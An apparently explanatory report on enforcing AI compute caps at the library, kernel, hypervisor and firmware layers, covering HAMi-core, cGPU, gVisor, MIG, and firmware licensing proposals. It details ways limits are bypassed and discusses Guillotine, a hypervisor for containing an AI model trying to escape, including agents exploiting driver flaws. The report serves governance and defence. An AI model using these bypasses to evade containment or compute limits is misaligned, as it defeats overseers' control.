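HAMi's *FAQ* describes the library's enforcement of memory and compute limits as "soft" and that of hardware partitioning as "hard". It recommends hardware partitioning where a customer contract or compliance rule requires strict separation. The developers could remove the switch or support nested containers, but the underlying problem would remain because it comes from where the library runs.

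### Why the same applies to any library

Whoever starts a program decides which code it loads. In HAMi-core's GitHub instructions for use outside Kubernetes, the user types one line to load the library and two more to set the limits. If the user leaves those lines out, the program runs without the limits. Kubernetes adds the library automatically, but the owner of a cluster also controls Kubernetes.

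A library also shares memory and privileges with the program it is supposed to limit. The processor enforces boundaries between programs, but these don't separate the library from the rest of the program. HAMi-core keeps its token count in the program's memory, where other code in the program can change it, deliberately or through an ordinary bug that overwrites the wrong part of memory.

A program can also send work to the GPU without going through the library, because it has its own queue for GPU commands. HAMi-core intercepts the usual functions for using that queue, but the whole program has permission to use it, so other code in the program can bypass those functions.

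Liu and colleagues conclude that GPU-sharing software without privileged access cannot enforce memory quotas on individual programs. They have a stake in this too, because they built Ghost, a competing system that works inside the kernel's part of the driver. Their conclusion can be true even though HAMi-core refused the excess memory in the T4 test. A library can refuse a request that passes through it, but it can't prevent a program from getting memory in another way, because it doesn't control the tables that determine which memory the GPU can use.

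A cap on total compute has a further problem because the library must store its count between runs. HAMi-core keeps its usage records in an ordinary file, and according to its instructions, users who run it locally should delete that file after changing a limit. Deleting it does little harm when the limit is a percentage share, but under a cap on total compute it would restore the whole allowance. Signing or encrypting the file would stop the owner from writing a false number into it, but the owner could save a copy on the first day and put it back a month later, with its signature still valid. Detecting this requires a counter outside the owner's control that only goes up, like the one O'Gara and colleagues propose for the chip.

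Finally, a library has no record of work that happens elsewhere. HAMi-core can coordinate programs that share a GPU on the same machine. But for training across several machines, HAMi starts separate containers, each with its own limit, and the training software connects them. Nothing in this arrangement adds up the model's training FLOP across containers. A developer whose container had used up its allowance could save the model and continue training in a new container.

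A library that blocks network connections has the same basic weakness, because a program can request a connection from the kernel without calling the library.

### Encryption, obfuscation and licence checks

Encrypting the library's code would make it harder to tamper with, but would not enforce the cap. The processor can only run decrypted instructions, so the code and its key have to appear in memory at some point, and the owner of an ordinary machine can read that memory. More importantly, encryption does not make a program load the library.

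Obfuscating the library, which means rewriting its code so that people find it hard to understand, can delay someone who wants to alter its count. Anyone can avoid that delay by leaving the library out, because they then don't need to understand its code.

A library with a licence check would refuse to work without a valid, signed licence. Sound cryptography can prevent the owner from forging a licence, but the program still acts on a yes-or-no result stored in its own memory. The owner can change that result or remove the check.

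A vendor could also make the library hard to do without, for example by putting the fast matrix-multiplication routines inside it. Programs would then run slower without the library, and many users wouldn't bother to remove it. But a company that spends heavily on training could write its own routines or pay someone to do so, and if one such company shared them, others could use them too. The vendor could instead keep something essential on a remote server, such as the key to an encrypted model, and send it only to users with compute left. The user doesn't control the server, so can't force it to release the key. But once the key is sent, it is in the user's memory, and the server relies on the library's report of how much compute the user has left.

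It helps if another layer requires programs to use the library. The kernel could refuse to start any program that lacks a signed copy, or the chip could reject work from unapproved code. The library would then only count the compute used, and anyone who wanted to get around the limit would have to defeat the kernel or the chip.

### What a library is good for

HAMi-core is still useful. Most people who exceed a quota do so by accident, and a library catches many of these cases with little overhead. In the T4 test, a program that kept requesting memory received an ordinary error, and the other programs on the GPU were unaffected. The carmaker NIO uses HAMi alongside hardware partitioning. CNCF's *NIO improves GPU utilization for autonomous driving workloads with HAMi* reports that the company needed fewer GPU hours and got more work done without losing stability.

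NIO also found that some compilers and libraries can conflict with the interception. This gives honest users a reason to turn the limit off, so an operator who finds it off can't assume that anyone meant to cheat.

A library is more useful when the user is a tenant without administrator rights and the operator controls how containers start. The operator can then make the file that loads the library read-only, reject containers that set the switch, and forbid nested containers. These measures close some of the documented gaps, but they depend on the kernel and the cluster's management software. A tenant who can run arbitrary code on the accelerator, or an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs, still has direct access to the accelerator's queue.

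Accounting is probably the best use of a library. A library can record which user and job requested each piece of work, information that accelerators generally lack. Its records are more informative when the operator compares them with readings from outside the container. According to HAMi's FAQ, NVIDIA's monitoring software still reports figures for the physical GPU, separately from HAMi's figures for each container. If the GPU was busy for 80 percent of an hour but the containers' records add up to 30 percent, some of the work probably bypassed the library, or the library miscounted. The comparison doesn't stop that work, but it alerts the operator. If the operator is also the developer under the cap, someone else has to make the comparison.

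### Asking for more than the quota

*HAMi-core and KAI Scheduler* (Song, 2026) points out that a container can display a small memory size even when nothing prevents it from using more. Jimmy Song, who writes about HAMi and takes part in its community, therefore warns against checking a limit by the number the system displays. Quotas can also go unenforced. By default, NVIDIA's KAI Scheduler, which assigns jobs to GPUs, records how much memory each job has requested but doesn't hold the job to that amount.

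Song recommends a negative test, in which the tester asks for more than the quota to see whether the system refuses. He tried it with KAI Scheduler and HAMi-core together on Google's cloud. Requests within the quota succeeded, and larger ones failed. But he calls the combination "rapidly maturing" and not yet fully usable, partly because some fixes to memory enforcement were still awaiting release.

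The same test works for a compute cap. A tester could give a job an allowance of 10^15 FLOP and have it multiply 4,096-by-4,096 matrices until something stops it. Each multiplication takes about 137 billion FLOP, so the job should stop after roughly 7,300 of them, or about a second on an H100 at full speed. HAMi-core would fail this test even when configured correctly, because it would slow the job to its share of the GPU but let it continue past the 7,300th multiplication.

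A library that keeps a true running total might pass, but one refusal only shows that the limit works for a program that calls the library. The tester should try again after a restart, in a second container, in another number format, and under each exception that the vendor lists. The documentation for HAMi-core's memory limit indicates that a request beyond the quota can succeed in a nested container. The tester should also measure usage from outside the container, because HAMi-core itself supplies the memory figures that a program reads inside the container.

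## Limits set by the operating system and the hypervisor

A limit in a software library fails because the library shares its memory and privileges with the program it is supposed to limit, whereas the kernel and the hypervisor keep theirs separate from the program's.

The operating system and the hypervisor can deny or revoke access to an accelerator, but neither normally counts the operations the accelerator performs. To enforce a FLOP cap, they therefore have to limit something else, such as hours of use or the fraction of the chip a program can use.

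### What the kernel can refuse or stop

A program makes a request to the kernel through a system call, which switches the processor to privileged mode and runs the kernel's code. Linux represents accelerators as device files. To use an NVIDIA GPU, a program opens the GPU's device file and sends commands to the driver through a system call named ioctl. If the kernel refuses to open the file, the program cannot get around the refusal by loading or omitting a library.

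Administrators usually set limits for control groups, which are sets of processes that the kernel manages together. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes how an administrator can attach a short checking program to a group. The kernel runs this program whenever a process in the group tries to open a device file, and blocks the attempt if the program returns zero. Another control caps the group's memory on the device, where the driver supports this. The cap includes memory that nested groups use, so a process can't evade it by starting a container inside another container, as it can with HAMi-core.

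None of the documented controls limits FLOP or GPU time. Kernel developers could add FLOP to the "miscellaneous" controller, which tracks current usage against a maximum. But that controller is for resources that programs give back when they finish, and a FLOP total only grows. A driver would also have to supply the FLOP count.

The kernel can also stop a running job. It can end any process, and the driver then reclaims the process's GPU queues and memory. It can pause a process too. On AMD GPUs, the kernel driver suspends a program's queues when it has to move their memory and resumes them afterwards, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues*. A time limit could use the same mechanism. If a queue has hung and can't be suspended, the driver resets it.

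### What the kernel can count

The kernel sets up a GPU job but normally takes no part in running it. *VUDA* (2026), a study of how graphics and computing can share NVIDIA GPUs, describes how the part of the driver inside the program requests a channel from the kernel. A channel is a command queue together with the state that the GPU needs to process it. The kernel assigns the channel to a group that receives slices of GPU time, and adds the group to a list that the GPU works through.

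The program then submits work by queuing its commands and writing the channel's number to the doorbell, according to NVIDIA's manual for its Volta chips. Neither step needs a system call.

Volta chips date from 2017, but Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, found the same path in NVIDIA's recent driver. AMD's user-mode queues work similarly, and Microsoft's *user mode work submission* page documents doorbells for Windows.

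A modified driver can put the kernel back in the path between programs and the GPU. Yan and colleagues did this to see which commands NVIDIA's closed-source code sends to the GPU. They changed the driver function that gives programs access to the doorbell, so that the processor interrupted the program each time it wrote there. The kernel could then read the new commands while the program was paused. The doorbell always returned zero when read, so they redirected the write to an ordinary page of memory, read the channel number from that page, and wrote it to the real doorbell.

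This gave them a complete record of submissions, including any that a library like HAMi-core would miss. But the commands don't include a FLOP count, so the kernel would have the same conversion problem as HAMi-core, and it would have to interrupt the program at every submission. On AMD's design, the kernel could also miss some work, because a GPU can add commands to its own queues without involving the main processor.

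AMD's driver has a testing option that disables the new user-mode queues, so that programs have to submit work through the kernel. The option may not help cap AI workloads, because KFD, AMD's existing interface for computing, already lets programs submit work directly. The driver's documentation compares the new queues to KFD's.

An unmodified kernel can reliably record how long a job has held a GPU. Multiplying that time by the chip's top speed gives an upper bound on the job's FLOP. For example, a job that holds one H100 for a day can't perform more than about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in FP8. An ordinary training job in BF16 at 40 percent utilisation would perform only a fifth of that, so a cap based on the upper bound would keep the job within its limit but stop it after it had used only a fifth of its allowance.

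### cGPU: sharing a GPU from inside the kernel

Alibaba Cloud's cGPU does roughly the same job as HAMi-core, but from the kernel. According to *What is cGPU?*, a kernel driver creates a virtual GPU for each container and enforces that container's limits on memory and computing power. Users don't have to recompile their programs or replace NVIDIA's libraries, and there is no extra library for a program to leave out.

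cGPU divides GPU time into slices and offers several policies for allocating them, which Alibaba Cloud's *Use cGPU by running the Docker command line* describes. Suppose the administrator has set a maximum of ten containers and only one is running. With fair-share scheduling, this container gets one slice in ten and the GPU is idle the rest of the time. With preemptive scheduling, cGPU skips the unused slices and the container gets the whole GPU. Only fair-share scheduling and a similar policy with fixed percentages could serve as a cap, but a company that wants to keep its GPUs busy has little reason to choose either.

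Alibaba Cloud tested two containers that shared an A10, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, with the second allotted twice the computing power of the first. When both trained an image-recognition model, the second processed 2.0 to 2.05 times as many images as the first. When they used TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running models efficiently, the ratio was 1.99 for single images but only 1.77 for batches of 128, so the first container was apparently getting more than its share. Alibaba Cloud offers these figures for reference only, and images per second is an indirect measure of computing time.

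For the fixed-percentage policy, Alibaba Cloud's *ack-cgpu component and changelog* gives steps of 5 percent and an error of plus or minus 5 percent as of 2022. If that means percentage points, a container with a 10 percent share could get 15 percent. Alibaba Cloud also describes a case in which a weighted limit fails. On a fast GPU, a small task may finish in one slice and leave the container's other slices unused, so the weights no longer determine how much work each container gets done.

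cGPU's memory limit has a much simpler weakness. Alibaba Cloud's *Disable the memory isolation feature of cGPU*, updated in March 2026, explains how to turn the limit off with a setting in the container's own specification. In the example, a container with a quota of 3 GiB used more than 15 GiB. There is a legitimate reason for the setting, because some AI software reserves all the GPU's memory when it starts and may fail if it finds only a small quota. But anyone who can write the specification can remove the limit, even though the kernel enforces it. For a cap, the operator would have to reject containers that use the setting, just as with HAMi-core's switch.

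Putting the limit in the kernel also makes bugs more damaging. A fault in HAMi-core affects the programs that load it. According to Alibaba Cloud's *usage notes for memory isolation capability of cgpu*, cGPU versions up to 1.5.7 have a known deadlock in the kernel driver that can crash the machine's operating system.

Other developers have chosen the same layer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Efficient Performance-Aware GPU Sharing with Compatibility and Isolation through Kernel Space Interception* that existing approaches work only with NVIDIA's CUDA software and isolate programs poorly, so one program's crash can disrupt everything else on the GPU.

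### gVisor: filtering calls to the driver

A kernel limit holds only as long as the program can't break into the kernel. GPU drivers are large and accept complicated commands, and a flaw in a driver could give a program the kernel's privileges. This matters most when the program is untrusted code or an AI agent that can search for flaws.

gVisor is a sandbox, originally from Google, that reduces this risk. It places a process called the sentry between the program and the kernel. The sentry handles most system calls itself, so the program rarely reaches the real kernel. It can't do this for a GPU, because only the real driver can operate the hardware. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, the sentry therefore forwards the program's GPU calls to the driver, but only those on an approved list. gVisor's developers compiled the list by running many GPU workloads and recording which calls they needed.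 A second filter in the kernel blocks all other driver calls, even if an attacker has taken over the sentry.

The filter has to match the driver closely. NVIDIA can change the format of the driver's calls between releases, so gVisor supports only selected driver versions and GPU models. It also provides only a few device files and leaves out those mainly used with partitioned GPUs.

gVisor's developers are frank about the limits of this approach. If the flaw is in a driver call on the approved list, gVisor passes the harmful call on like any other. gVisor doesn't check the memory areas that a program tells the GPU to read or write, and it adds no hardware isolation beyond what NVIDIA's driver sets up. The developers therefore tell users to keep the driver up to date whether or not they use gVisor.

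gVisor doesn't limit computation either. Its developers report almost no slowdown for GPU-heavy programs, which makes sense if the filter handles calls to the driver while most work goes straight to the doorbell. Its use for a compute cap is to protect whatever component of the kernel keeps the time.

### Administrators, open drivers and signed modules

None of these limits binds the machine's administrator, who can install a different kernel or driver. NVIDIA made this easier in May 2022, when it released the kernel part of its Linux driver as open source, under licences that allow anyone to modify it. The open version became the default for GPUs of the Turing generation and later from driver version R560, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia transitioning to open-source GPU kernel modules for Linux* reported. NVIDIA provides instructions for compiling and installing the source code, so if it added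 a compute limit there, an administrator could compile a version without it. Removing a check is usually easier than adding one, and Yan and colleagues changed the same driver to watch the doorbell.

Keeping the driver closed would have made such changes harder, but an administrator could still patch the compiled driver. Open code also lets a regulator check what a limit does.

Linux can refuse drivers that lack an approved signature. Most drivers are kernel modules, pieces of code that the kernel loads while it is running. *Kernel module signing facility*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the check. Whoever builds the kernel creates a pair of keys, signs the modules with the private key and builds the public key into the kernel. In restrictive mode, the kernel loads only modules whose signature matches a key it holds. It accepts a new key only if a key it already holds has signed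 the new one. The builder can destroy the private key after signing the modules so that nobody can use it to sign others.

In permissive mode, the kernel loads unsigned modules but marks itself as "tainted". An inspector could look for that mark, but an administrator who has replaced the kernel can remove it.

Module signing stops an administrator from loading an altered driver in the normal way only if the administrator can't replace the kernel. One who can replace it can build a kernel that leaves out the signature check or uses a new key pair, which the standard build process creates automatically. Preventing this requires secure boot, in which the firmware refuses to start an unapproved kernel.

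An altered kernel can also under-report a job's GPU time, and nothing inside the machine can be relied on to reveal the error. To check the kernel's records, an outsider would need an independent measurement, such as the machine's electricity use, or a signed statement from the hardware about which kernel it started.

### How a hypervisor separates virtual machines

Cloud tenants can replace the kernel, so providers put the limit beneath it, in the hypervisor, which controls the memory and devices of each virtual machine, or guest.

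The processor translates a guest program's memory addresses twice. It first uses the guest kernel's tables to translate them into what the guest treats as physical addresses. It then translates those into real physical addresses, using tables that only the hypervisor can change. If the hypervisor's tables for a guest leave out a block of memory, no address the guest uses will lead to it.

An accelerator can read and write the machine's main memory without going through the processor's tables. Without a safeguard, a tenant who controls an accelerator could use it to alter the hypervisor and any limit stored there. A circuit called the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) prevents this. It translates every address that a device uses, and the hypervisor gives it tables that contain only the guest's memory.

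The separation is not perfect. Guests and the hypervisor share parts of the processor, such as its caches, and Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) warn in *GUILLOTINE* that traces left there can leak information about the hypervisor. The hypervisor's code may also have flaws, but a hypervisor usually offers guests fewer functions to attack than a full kernel offers its programs.

### Three ways to give a virtual machine a GPU

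In passthrough, the hypervisor gives a guest the whole GPU, and the guest's kernel runs the NVIDIA driver and controls the device. According to Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines*, a guide for users of an open-source cloud platform, the host needs only a generic open-source driver. The operator therefore has no NVIDIA software on the host to read the GPU's utilisation while the guest is using it. The operator can still limit how many GPUs a tenant gets and for how long, and can take them back.

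A virtual GPU gives a guest part of a device. The operator chooses a profile, which fixes the guest's share of the memory. An L40S, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB, can serve two guests with 24 GB each or as many as 48 guests with 1 GB each. These guests take turns on the same cores, so each guest's share of computing time depends on the scheduler. If the scheduler lets a guest use time that others leave idle, as cGPU's preemptive policy does, a guest alone on the GPU may get nearly all the computing time.

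On recent GPUs, the profile setting disappears when the host restarts, and no guest can use the virtual GPU until the operator sets it again. Cozystack therefore advises against using its version in production unless that step is automated. For a compute cap, though, this is the right way to fail, because losing the setting blocks access instead of removing the limit.

NVIDIA's virtual GPUs also have a working system for commercial usage licences. Software in the guest requests a licence from a server, and some profiles run in a reduced mode if they still lack one after a grace period. The licence covers the right to use the software, and the system does not count FLOP.

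The third option is a hardware partition. NVIDIA's MIG splits a supported GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own cores and memory. A guest can't use cores from another partition, even when those cores are idle. This works as a limit only if the host controls the partitioning, since a guest with the whole GPU could change the partitions itself.

| Method | What the operator can cap | What the operator can't see |
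|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | Number of GPUs, hours of use | FLOP; usually utilisation too |
| Virtual GPU | Memory, hours, and time share if the scheduler enforces it | FLOP |
| Hardware partition (MIG) | Number of cores, memory, hours | FLOP |

With all three methods, the guest normally sends its commands to the GPU directly, so the operator can't count the operations.

### A FLOP/s ceiling from a partition

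A hardware partition can still enforce a speed limit, and adding a time limit caps the total compute. Suppose a rule limits a tenant to 10^15 FLOP/s in any number format, and the operator has H100s split into seven equal partitions.

The whole chip can reach 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, so each partition can reach about 141 trillion. In FP8 the speed doubles to about 283 trillion. The operator doesn't know which format the tenant will use, so it has to assume the faster one. Three partitions can reach at most 848 trillion FLOP/s, which is within the rule. Four could reach 1,130 trillion, which is not, so the operator gives the tenant three.

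To cap the total at 10^21 FLOP as well, the operator can end the lease after 13 days. Three partitions running in FP8 at full speed for the full 13 days would perform about 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The operator needs neither a meter nor a report from the tenant, and the tenant can't exceed the cap by switching formats or rewriting the program.

The drawback is a large safety margin. A tenant who trains in BF16 at 40 percent utilisation gets about 170 trillion FLOP/s from the three partitions, roughly a sixth of the permitted speed. When the lease ends, the tenant has used only about a fifth of the permitted total. The operator could offer longer leases to tenants who use slower formats, but would then need evidence of what runs inside the guest.

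The ceiling also applies to each lease separately, so a tenant could get around it by renting three partitions from each of several cloud providers, or by continuing to train the same model under a new lease.

### The conflict with confidential computing

Inspecting a guest's memory would tell the operator much more about what the tenant is doing. An ordinary hypervisor can do this because it controls the tables that map the guest's memory. But many customers don't want their cloud provider to be able to read their data or copy their models, and confidential computing is designed to prevent this. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can join the protected environment, so that data stays encrypted as it moves between the processor and the GPU.

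There are safety arguments both for and against giving the hypervisor access to a model's memory. Mickens and colleagues want a hypervisor that can read and change everything a dangerous model has in memory. But they also cite a study by Nevo and others on preventing the theft of AI models. The study's two highest security levels require models to run in a confidential computing environment, which is designed to block that access. An operator can't fully satisfy both demands with the same hypervisor.

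Confidential computing hides what a guest is computing, but the hypervisor still controls whether the guest runs at all. It can limit the guest's compute by withholding a GPU, ending a lease or assigning a smaller partition. The example with three partitions would work just as well for an encrypted guest, because the operator doesn't need to see what the guest is computing.

Rules that depend on the purpose of the computation are harder to enforce. An operator who can't inspect the guest can't distinguish training from inference or check which model the tenant has loaded. Detailed performance readings may also be unavailable, since they can leak information about the protected work. One solution is to put the meter inside the protected environment and have it send only a signed total. The operator and the tenant would then both have to trust the meter's code, and the tenant would need assurance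 that it sent nothing else. The meter would also rely on the environment's protection, which attackers with physical access to the machine have broken before.

### Cloud customers and owners

A limit set in the hypervisor holds even if a cloud customer runs a custom kernel in the guest, because the customer can't replace the hypervisor. It also holds against an AI agent that takes over the guest, unless the agent finds a flaw in the hypervisor.

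Some cloud providers also rent out machines with no hypervisor between the customer and the hardware. The provider can still count these machines and switch them off, but it can't divide a GPU or limit the customer's share of GPU time from below the customer's kernel.

A limit in the hypervisor doesn't bind the machine's owner, who can start the machine without a hypervisor or install one with the limit removed. It would bind a company with its own data centres only if the firmware would start only an approved hypervisor and the company couldn't change the firmware.

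Some failures at this layer are visible from outside the hypervisor. If a GPU draws a lot of power when the records show that no guest is using it, either the records are wrong or something is running without authorisation.

### Guillotine

Guillotine is a proposed hypervisor designed to contain an AI model that is trying to escape. It would require new processors as well as new software. Mickens and Radway of Harvard University and Netravali of Princeton presented it at a 2025 workshop on operating systems. The paper reports no prototype or measurements.

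In an ordinary computer, the hypervisor and its guests take turns on the same processor cores. Guillotine runs the hypervisor and the AI model on separate cores. The hypervisor cores have their own memory, which is not physically connected to the model cores. The hypervisor cores can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power. They can also prevent the model cores from running newly written code, which is meant to stop a model from rewriting itself.

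To use a GPU, a network card or any other device, a model core must write a request into shared memory and alert a hypervisor core, which examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the device. Unlike the doorbell design, this would give the hypervisor a record of all the work that the model core sends to the GPU, without the special trap that Yan and colleagues built.

The system has six levels of isolation:

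1. Standard: the model can use its approved connections.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more of them.
3. Severed: the model has no connections, but its cores stay on for examination.
4. Offline: all cores are off and the cables are disconnected.
5. Decapitation: the cables are damaged, so that someone has to replace them before a restart.
6. Immolation: the hardware is destroyed, for example by fire or flooding.

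The software can move the system only to a stricter level of isolation. Any three of the system's seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. If the hypervisor cores and the administrators' console lose contact with each other, the system goes offline.

Mickens and colleagues recognise that none of this helps if a developer runs the model on other hardware. They therefore propose legally requiring developers to use a Guillotine-type system for models that pose systemic risk. Regulators would check compliance through remote attestation and in-person visits. Developers who followed best practice would face less legal liability if something went wrong.

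Guillotine is designed for models that have finished training, so it doesn't cover the training runs that most proposed compute caps target. It also has no FLOP meter, and if designers added one to the hypervisor cores, those cores would again have to convert GPU commands into FLOP. Speed may be a bigger obstacle, because Guillotine would have a second core examine every request, and even HAMi-core's brief checks noticeably reduced throughput in VG and PS's tests. Without a prototype, nobody can say how much slower a large model would run.

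The decision to raise the isolation level depends partly on a detector that recognises dangerous behaviour. Mickens and colleagues suggest several existing techniques for it but otherwise treat it as a black box. A compute cap needs no such detector, because the hypervisor only has to compare a number with a limit.

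## Limits set by firmware: the BIOS, the management controller and the accelerator

An owner can replace a machine's kernel and hypervisor, so the next place to consider putting a limit is the firmware, which starts before them. The accelerator's own firmware could enforce a limit. People sometimes call this a "BIOS-level FLOP limit", which is inaccurate because the BIOS is the main board's firmware and has no way to count an accelerator's operations, and because the most detailed design for using accelerator firmware counts clock cycles instead of FLOP.

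### What the BIOS can set

BIOS settings control what the BIOS does at power-on. On a typical server, an administrator can use them to disable a slot so that the operating system never finds the accelerator in it, turn on the IOMMU, and choose the boot device.

Disabling slots is the closest the BIOS comes to a compute limit. If it enabled only four of a server's eight H100s, the server's top speed would fall from about 8 × 10^15 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This wouldn't cap total compute, because the owner could run the four chips for as long as they lasted. The BIOS can't count the compute used either, because programs send their commands straight to the accelerator. Some BIOS code can interrupt the operating system after startup, in a special processor mode, but it would have to rely on whatever figures the accelerator reported.

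A BIOS limit would also be part of the server rather than the accelerator, so an owner could avoid it by moving the accelerator to a server with a different BIOS. One form of the H100, for example, is a card that fits a standard slot.

The BIOS is more useful for deciding which software may start. With UEFI secure boot, it checks the signature on the operating system or hypervisor, so it can protect a limit in either layer. But most servers let the owner turn this check off or add new keys, because many owners need to install their own systems. Secure boot on these servers protects the owner from intruders, but it doesn't prevent the owner from starting a system without the limit.

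Part of the confusion may arise because a GPU has its own "video BIOS". NVIDIA (2022) lists one in its product brief for the H100 card, stored in a one-megabyte memory chip. A limit there would at least be in the device it is meant to restrict.

### The management controller

Most data-centre servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main board. It has its own processor, firmware and network connection, and works even when the rest of the server is off. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off, read temperatures and power use, and install firmware.

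The H100 card has a low-speed management connection, separate from the one that carries its data. According to NVIDIA's brief, the card's power limit can range from 200 to 350 watts. Depending on the server, the management controller may be able to lower that limit as well as read the card's power use.

Lowering the power limit slows the chip by an amount that depends on the workload, and the owner can compensate by running the chip longer. Power readings could support an energy-based estimate of compute, like the one tested on two V100s, with the same uncertainty about number formats. The controller doesn't receive the GPU's commands, so it can't count the operations in them.

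The management controller could enforce a crude limit by switching the server off on a set date. But the owner normally administers the controller and can install different firmware on many controller models, so the limit would bind a tenant but not the owner.

The H100 can already slow or stop itself without help from the BIOS or the management controller. The card halves its clock speed at two degrees above its temperature limit and shuts down at five degrees above it. It also won't start if the power connector signals that too little power is available. A licensing scheme would add another condition under which the chip stops.

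### Firmware on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs

Besides the cores that do the arithmetic, an NVIDIA GPU contains several small processors that manage it. The GPU System Processor (GSP) is the most important of these while the GPU is running. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, it takes over initialisation and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the server's main processor. NVIDIA's notes on the firmware, quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, describe the GPU's driver as split between the main processor and the GSP.

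The GSP's firmware comes with the driver as an ordinary file on the server's disk. An owner can replace the file, but the GPU checks the replacement before running it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes this check for the Ampere generation, which preceded the H100. The root of trust is a small program in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. It starts a second program, which authenticates the GSP firmware and runs it. An owner can rewrite the open-source kernel part of the driver, but a signature protects the GSP part.

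Another program, in the video BIOS, verifies firmware for several of the GPU's controllers after each reset, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*.

The H100 and the later Blackwell generation have a simpler arrangement, in which a dedicated security processor starts as soon as the GPU receives power. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it runs independently of the server's main processor and has finished its own secure boot by the time the Linux driver loads. Changing the server's BIOS or operating system doesn't remove this check.

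Some cards have an additional security chip outside the GPU, called the CEC. When NVIDIA ran short of these chips, it began selling versions of the A100 and five other Ampere cards without them. Its notice to customers, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, says these cards keep secure boot and rollback protection but lose firmware attestation and the ability to revoke keys. An owner of such a card could install firmware that limits compute, but the card couldn't give a regulator a signed statement that the firmware was there.

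Rollback protection also has a drawback for honest owners. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists firmware versions for HGX Hopper, the server boards that carry several H100-generation GPUs. For owners who use NVIDIA's confidential-computing features, NVIDIA doesn't support going back from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. An earlier version, 1.6.0, had a fault that could make a GPU lose its connection during start-up in one security mode. If a new release had a similar fault, an owner who couldn't go back would have to wait for NVIDIA to fix it.

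### The CNAS and RAND proposals

Offline licensing builds on these features. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the research organisation RAND each published a report proposing it. Both reports focused mainly on export controls, which are hard to enforce once a chip has left the country.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had approved, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. If researchers found a flaw in the firmware, users would have to install the corrected version to keep using their chips.

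CNAS argues that companies already use most of the necessary technology. Google, for example, uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that chips in its data centres haven't been compromised. But commercial versions rarely have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS therefore suggests starting with licences in firmware, then making chips show evidence of tampering, and finally making them resist it. It estimates that the hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

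RAND's report, by Gabriel Kulp, Lennart Heim and others, proposes a design for enforcing limits on the chip, which Ansari (2026) summarises in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, data transfers and power. RAND proposes adding logic that compares such counters with maximum values in a licence. When the licence expires, the GPU would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a product that lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have.

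A chip slowed to 1 percent of its normal speed can still compute. Ten thousand expired H100s would be as fast as 100 normal ones and, at 40 percent utilisation, would take eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft agreement, in less than ten months. To enforce a cap that low, expired chips would have to stop completely.

### Petrie's design, step by step

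The CNAS and RAND reports left out many technical details. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, tried to fill them in for the simplest version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. He wanted it to be ready within a year and to cause little trouble for owners who have a regulator's approval. It would work as follows:

1. The chip powers on and performs secure boot. It checks that the firmware carries the chip maker's signature and that its version is no older than the minimum stored on the chip.
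2. The firmware looks in local memory for a licence. This is a small file that contains a number of clock cycles, the ID of the chip it is for, and an ID of its own. A regulator has signed these fields with a private key.
3. The firmware checks the licence. The chip ID has to match, the licence ID has to be higher than any the chip has used before, and the allowance has to make sense (a negative number would not). It then checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
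4. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, requests a licence and refuses to compute.
5. If one passes, the firmware records its ID as used and then adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The chip works normally while the meter counts down with each clock cycle.
7. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware goes back to step 2.

In step 5, the chip records the licence before it adds the allowance because, in the opposite order, a well-timed power failure could let the owner use the same licence twice. The drawback is that the owner loses a licence if the power fails between the two actions.

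The chip can store several licences, so an approved owner's work doesn't have to stop each time one expires. It also doesn't need a network connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could email the regulator a list of chip IDs and carry the licences in on a storage device.

Petrie doesn't specify which processor on the chip should run the licensing code, because he wrote about AI chips in general and chip makers publish little about their designs. On an NVIDIA GPU, the GSP seems the natural choice, since it already manages the chip while programs run.

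He gives four reasons for metering clock cycles. Cycles roughly measure time, which is easy to write rules about. He wants to turn chips on or off, so he doesn't need a fine-grained measure of what they do. Every AI chip can count its cycles. And a chip probably has several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering.

These are good reasons to use a licence to enforce export controls, which govern whether a customer may have the chip at all. They are weaker for a compute cap, because a regulator would have to limit the number of licences and convert FLOP into cycles to set that number.

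### What 10^15 cycles allow

Petrie's example licence covers 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles per second (1.8 GHz), it would last

10^15 ÷ (1.8 × 10^9 × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 6.4 days.

At that clock rate, an H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in dense BF16 arithmetic, or about 550,000 operations per cycle. The licence therefore allows at most about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP in that format.

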